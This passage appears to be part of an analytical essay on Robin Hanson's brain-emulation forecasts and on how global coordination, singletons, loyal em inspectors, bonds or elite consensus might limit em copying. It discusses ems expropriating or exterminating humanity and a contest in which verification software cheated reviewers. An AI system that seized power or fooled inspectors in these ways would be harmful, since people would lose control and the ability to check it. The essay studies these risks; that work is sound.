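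Hanson expects humans to end up with only a small fraction of total wealth, because they would invest badly and spend too much. Overspending alone would have to be extreme to shrink their share that much within the em era. Suppose humans start with 99% of wealth, ems have the other 1%, and both earn returns that would double their money every month. If humans spent a tenth of their returns and ems spent nothing, humans would still own about 95% after two years. If humans spent half, they would own about 2%. Humans seem more likely to lose control through poor investments or theft.

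Fitch suggested writing obligations to humans into the contracts that ems accept before they exist, such as a promise to leave Earth after a year and a half. "Yeah, that's just not going to work," Hanson replied. He compared humans in the em era to farmers during industrialisation, who lost their central place to a new way of life, and advised people to hope that their children become ems. He did not explain why the contracts would fail. One possible reason, based on the growth argument, is that a city that demanded burdensome promises would grow more slowly than one that did not. Another is that the promise would be hard to enforce, because a typical em would have experienced 1,500 subjective years by the time it fell due.

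Owners might also lose their property altogether. In the book, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems will let humans keep their wealth, because both groups would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year is about 40%, because many em generations pass in that time.

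To reach 40%, Caplan needs about 100 generations in the year:

*1 − 0.995^100 = about 0.39*

An em running 1,000 times faster than a human experiences only 1,000 years in one calendar year. At 25 years per generation, that is 40 generations and a risk of about 18%. The calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent of the last, although institutions that had survived for centuries might be safer than new ones. Neither correction makes the danger small. Caplan presents the 40% figure as a consequence of Hanson's assumptions, not as his own forecast, since he expects ems to be docile.

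Hanson did not dispute the figure. He said Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what came next. Caplan later reported on Econlib that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30%.

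## What kind of global coordination could make limits hold

Hanson's forecast has made an exception for global coordination from the start. In 1994 he wrote that "without world government or strong multi-lateral agreements", some country would eventually develop uploads, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them. *The Age of Em* makes a similar exception for the far future.

Governments might not agree on a limit until a permissive city had already appeared. Suppose the city begins with a ten-thousandth of the world's output and the rest of the world doesn't grow. If the city's output doubles every month, it passes 1% of world output in the seventh month and overtakes the rest of the world in the fourteenth. Other countries would have about a year to cut off the city's supplies or threaten it. If its output doubles every year, as Binder's estimates for robots suggest, they would have about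 thirteen years.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that anything short of global control would make limits hold. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two ways in which competition among uploads could destroy what people value. Uploads might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until no conscious being was left. Or they might stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because uploads who joke, play and fall in love get less done. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads to either outcome by default, and asks what people could do if it does.

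Governments acting together could try to ban minds that give up a fuller life by outsourcing their thought. Bostrom thinks this would fail because, as in Hanson's wage argument, a few willing people would be enough to defeat the ban. He prefers to tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that keep a fuller life, because firms could still outsource the tasks where it helps most.

A country that limits brain emulations lowers its own output, so selection starts to work between countries instead of within them. A government that expects to fall behind may drop its limits before that happens. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce.

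The argument applies only to rules that make a country less productive. Bostrom makes an exception for policies that happen to maximise productivity, so a ban on torture could survive without a singleton if coerced ems do worse work. The exception doesn't cover a limit on creating ems, because an em economy grows by adding workers.

### Copies as police

A singleton would still have to find people who copy themselves in secret. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that it could use copies of a loyal em as police. A government would test one em's loyalty at length, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software, and save the em in that state. It could then run as many copies as it needed, even one for each ordinary resident. Each copy would work briefly, then be ended and replaced with a fresh one before experience could change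 its views. Shulman calls a group of ems who accept this a "superorganism" because its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Two states that distrust each other could check compliance with a treaty in the same way. Each would supply copies of an em loyal to it for joint inspection teams, which would enter both countries. Any member of a team could raise the alarm alone. Messages out of the team would be short and public, to prevent coded messages, and the inspectors would regularly be restored to their saved state. A country could then let them in without giving its rival information to use in an attack.

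Assigning an inspector to every resident would double a city's hardware bill if inspectors and residents ran at the same speed. A city that paid this alone would quickly fall behind its rivals, but under a treaty that covered everyone, its rivals would have to pay too.

Hanson replied in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that teams and firms share values fairly well, but nations and the world do so much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs diverge, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Restricting everyone to brief copies of a single em would therefore slow innovation. He also argued that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman expects. He thought em organisations would be at most somewhat larger than today's.

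This is a good objection to the idea that superorganisms would take over the world economy, but a weaker objection to using them as inspectors, because inspection is a narrow job that may not need much innovation. Hanson also grants that copies of one highly trained em, all doing similar work, would find it easier to agree on values.

The software around the inspectors may be a bigger weakness. Shulman suggests protecting them from tampering with an open-source program that both sides could read. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 contest that shows how this can fail. For an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty, contestants had to write software that cheated but looked harmless to expert reviewers. The software was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and report only whether they matched. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed,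 so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead and a state could have taken credit for dismantling fakes. Similarly, even perfectly loyal em inspectors could report that all was well because someone had altered what they saw.

Shulman's method also requires ems. Governments that wanted to limit copying could exempt em police, but those that wanted no ems at all would have to rely on human inspectors. Competition might also give ems quite inhuman values before they managed to coordinate. Shulman therefore recommends selecting and training the earliest ems carefully, so that any singleton they form keeps values closer to human ones.

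### Three ways out of competition

In a paper written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi gives a broader account of when people can escape competition. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition produces it and almost no one would have chosen it. His historical example is farming, which left early farmers sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nearly everyone ended up farming, though nobody had chosen that outcome.

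Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so strong that a society can ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least:

*P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)*

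Assadi does not recommend any numbers. Someone who put these at 50%, 60% and 70% would get a minimum of 21%. To dismiss the possibility, a person has to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

A world government could enforce a limit on creating emulations without worrying about foreign competitors. States might form one voluntarily, though Assadi notes that today's global bodies mostly rely on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are seeking weapons. A country could also create a world government by conquest, perhaps after growing much faster than its rivals. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. That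 rise would take about seven months if the country's economy doubled monthly while the others didn't grow.

Ems could therefore bring about the world government that a limit on creating ems needs, but it would be the government that had allowed copying. Once it had no rivals, it could impose a limit without falling behind. By then it might not want one, because, as Assadi points out, competition can change what the people in charge value, and lenders would already have spent months financing the ems most willing to copy themselves.

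Assadi's example of coordination without a government is Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. This presumably worked because anyone whose spot was taken would notice and object. A hidden em, by contrast, harms its competitors only slightly, and they may never learn that it exists.

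States also struggle to bind themselves to a treaty. Assadi discusses a proposal for each country to deposit a large sum, which it would lose if it cheated. Such a deposit works badly when the gains from cheating grow exponentially. Suppose a country deposits a full year of its national output and then starts a secret em sector equal to 1% of its economy. If that sector doubles every month, its total output will exceed the deposit after about ten months. If it doubles every year, this takes just over six years, giving inspectors more time to find it.

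A strong defensive advantage would protect a cautious society without any agreement. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. Nuclear weapons might similarly protect a rich country that refused to make ems. North Korea, for example, has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. Shulman describes how this protection might fail. Human attackers would see a war that destroyed 90% of their population as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses with fresh copies and might accept the risk.

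Even a perfect defence would preserve a society's limit on ems only at home. Ems would still multiply elsewhere and take unowned resources. Bostrom considers this a disaster even if the cautious society survives unharmed, because it would lose nearly all of its share of the future.

### What governments might agree to

Governments would also need a rule to agree on. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests limiting the creation of minds either by requiring anyone who makes one to post a bond large enough to meet its needs or by issuing a fixed quota of permits. A person who made copies might also have to share one vote with them, so that nobody could win an election by copying voters. These are rules for a single society, and the paper does not explain how rival states would come to adopt them.

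Any guaranteed income for ems would need some limit of this kind. Otherwise, people could keep making copies who qualified for payments until the money ran out.

A bond would restrain copying less when interest rates are higher. Keeping the invented em lawyer running costs 1,000 dollars a year. If hardware prices stay constant and savings double every month, a bond of about 120 dollars would cover that cost forever. If savings double every 15 years, as the economy does today, the bond would be about 21,600 dollars. A bond would therefore slow copying least in the fast-growing economy that Hanson expects. A quota would limit copying at any growth rate, but it would keep ems scarce and their pay high, which would make each hidden copy more profitable.

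Shulman and Bostrom suggest protecting limits on brain emulations by creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold them. That could make a global agreement last, but a country that did this alone would still face rivals whose emulations didn't want to uphold the limits.

### Costly rules that last anyway

Governments already keep rules that seem to hold their economies back. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. He suggests that such rules may not survive indefinitely because they depend on two current conditions. People are rich enough to afford them, and technology has changed too fast for selection to eliminate the countries with worse rules. An em economy could remove both conditions, since most workers would earn little more than their running costs and successful ones could multiply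 in months.

In his 2020 blog post *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson asks why competition does not break these rules now, and why one country giving up a technology does not make others keener to try it. He answers that elites around the world talk to each other and reach a consensus, which regulators follow because they would be blamed more for a failure if they had departed from it. He compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree. His examples include nuclear power, aircraft, radio spectrum and human cloning. Many people had expected China to defy the consensus against cloning, but it did not.

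This account makes Hanson's forecast about ems less certain. If elites could prevent every country from breaking ranks on cloning, they might do the same with brain scanning. Hanson also cites the economist John Nye's point that only a few countries can work on a new technology at first, and later ones hesitate to defy the standards those few have set. A limit on ems might therefore need the agreement of only a few governments at the start.

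However, countries would gain much more by defying limits on ems. A cloned baby takes about twenty years to start work, so a country that allows cloning gains no quick economic advantage, whereas a copied em starts work immediately. The existing rules show that a consensus can survive when defying it brings small or slow gains, but they are weak evidence about a case where the first country to defect could dominate the others within two years.

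A consensus can also change everywhere at once. Hanson notes that policy now varies more over time than between places. He cites early 2020, when health authorities around the world switched to lockdowns and masks after elites changed their minds. A worldwide limit on ems could end just as abruptly, even without competition between cities.

Hanson thinks forager values would probably decline in an age of em, because he believes people return to them when they feel rich and safe. That could explain why em societies would drop the old rules, but not how the first em city would get permission to start. In his 2026 post *Staying Like Foragers*, he describes elite consensus as still powerful and blames it for what he considers severe over-regulation of nuclear technology, genetic engineering and AI. As a test, he asked three language models to list and classify Western cultural changes. Among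 the changes they could classify, 89% of those from the past century moved towards forager ways, compared with 37% of those from 1400 to 1726. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose and scored the changes.

In that post, Hanson expects our civilisation to fall and less forager-like ones to replace it, perhaps built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim. Competition still prevails, but it takes generations. The two forecasts are compatible if a global consensus delays ems for a long time and then breaks down quickly once some place defies it. Hanson's later work therefore gives more reason to expect a long delay than *The Age of Em* did.

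### Whether success would be desirable

In 1994 Hanson hoped that governments would not try to stop ems. He thought nearly everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. If ems cut the value of future wages by 90% and tripled the value of shares, someone with $600,000 in future wages and $400,000 in shares would end up with $1.26 million. Someone with the same wages but no shares would be left with $60,000. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify their assets. He and Bostrom both prefer taxing ems to banning them, but Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep such a tax in place.

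But Hanson warned against especially heavy taxes on ems because he wanted them to live among humans as full members of society. He wrote that one reason short people do not rise up and kill tall people is that some of their best friends are tall. Revolts are more common among slaves and other groups that society keeps apart. He therefore opposed treating ems as property or banishing them to space. A tax large enough to compensate every displaced worker might conflict with this advice.

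Hanson also argued that delay makes the transition more sudden and more unequal, because computers keep improving while politicians hold ems back. If computing costs halve every two years, an em that would cost $1 million a year to run today would cost about $1,000 a year after a twenty-year ban. The first ems could then run fast and copy themselves widely. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. Hanson thought a sudden change would also carry a greater risk of war and unrest.

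This is a strong argument against a limit that will eventually fail, but it doesn't apply to one that lasts. Even a temporary limit could help if people used the time to buy the shares Hanson recommends or to agree on how to treat ems.

Lasting limits might require a world government, a prospect Hanson has grown more worried about. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he suggests that global governance could make the whole world system decay, as some other systems do with age. *Beware Competent World Govt* warns of a world government that works well but has bad values, which he considers worse. He thinks a world government is likely eventually, partly because people are so eager to decide their future together.

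Caplan shares the concern, though he disagrees with Hanson about much else. Writing for Econlib (2005), he argued that totalitarian states have trouble with succession. They need to expose future leaders to the outside world to keep up with their rivals, but what those leaders see there may weaken their faith in the system. Caplan called movement towards a world government the great political danger, because such a government would have no rivals. He called anything that solved the succession problem the great technological danger. Shulman's loyal copies might solve it, since a ruler could save a trusted successor and restart it from the saved version whenever its views began to change. Shulman acknowledges that the same police who enforce a limit on copying could maintain a permanent tyranny.

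Assadi takes these dangers seriously but does not think they are decisive. If competition permanently cut off most of what humanity could have achieved, the loss might be comparable to extinction, even if life remained worth living. He leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He also doubts that people could do much to prevent one, because their decisions matter less the more competition shapes history. He suggests that agreements among many states may be more promising than a world government.
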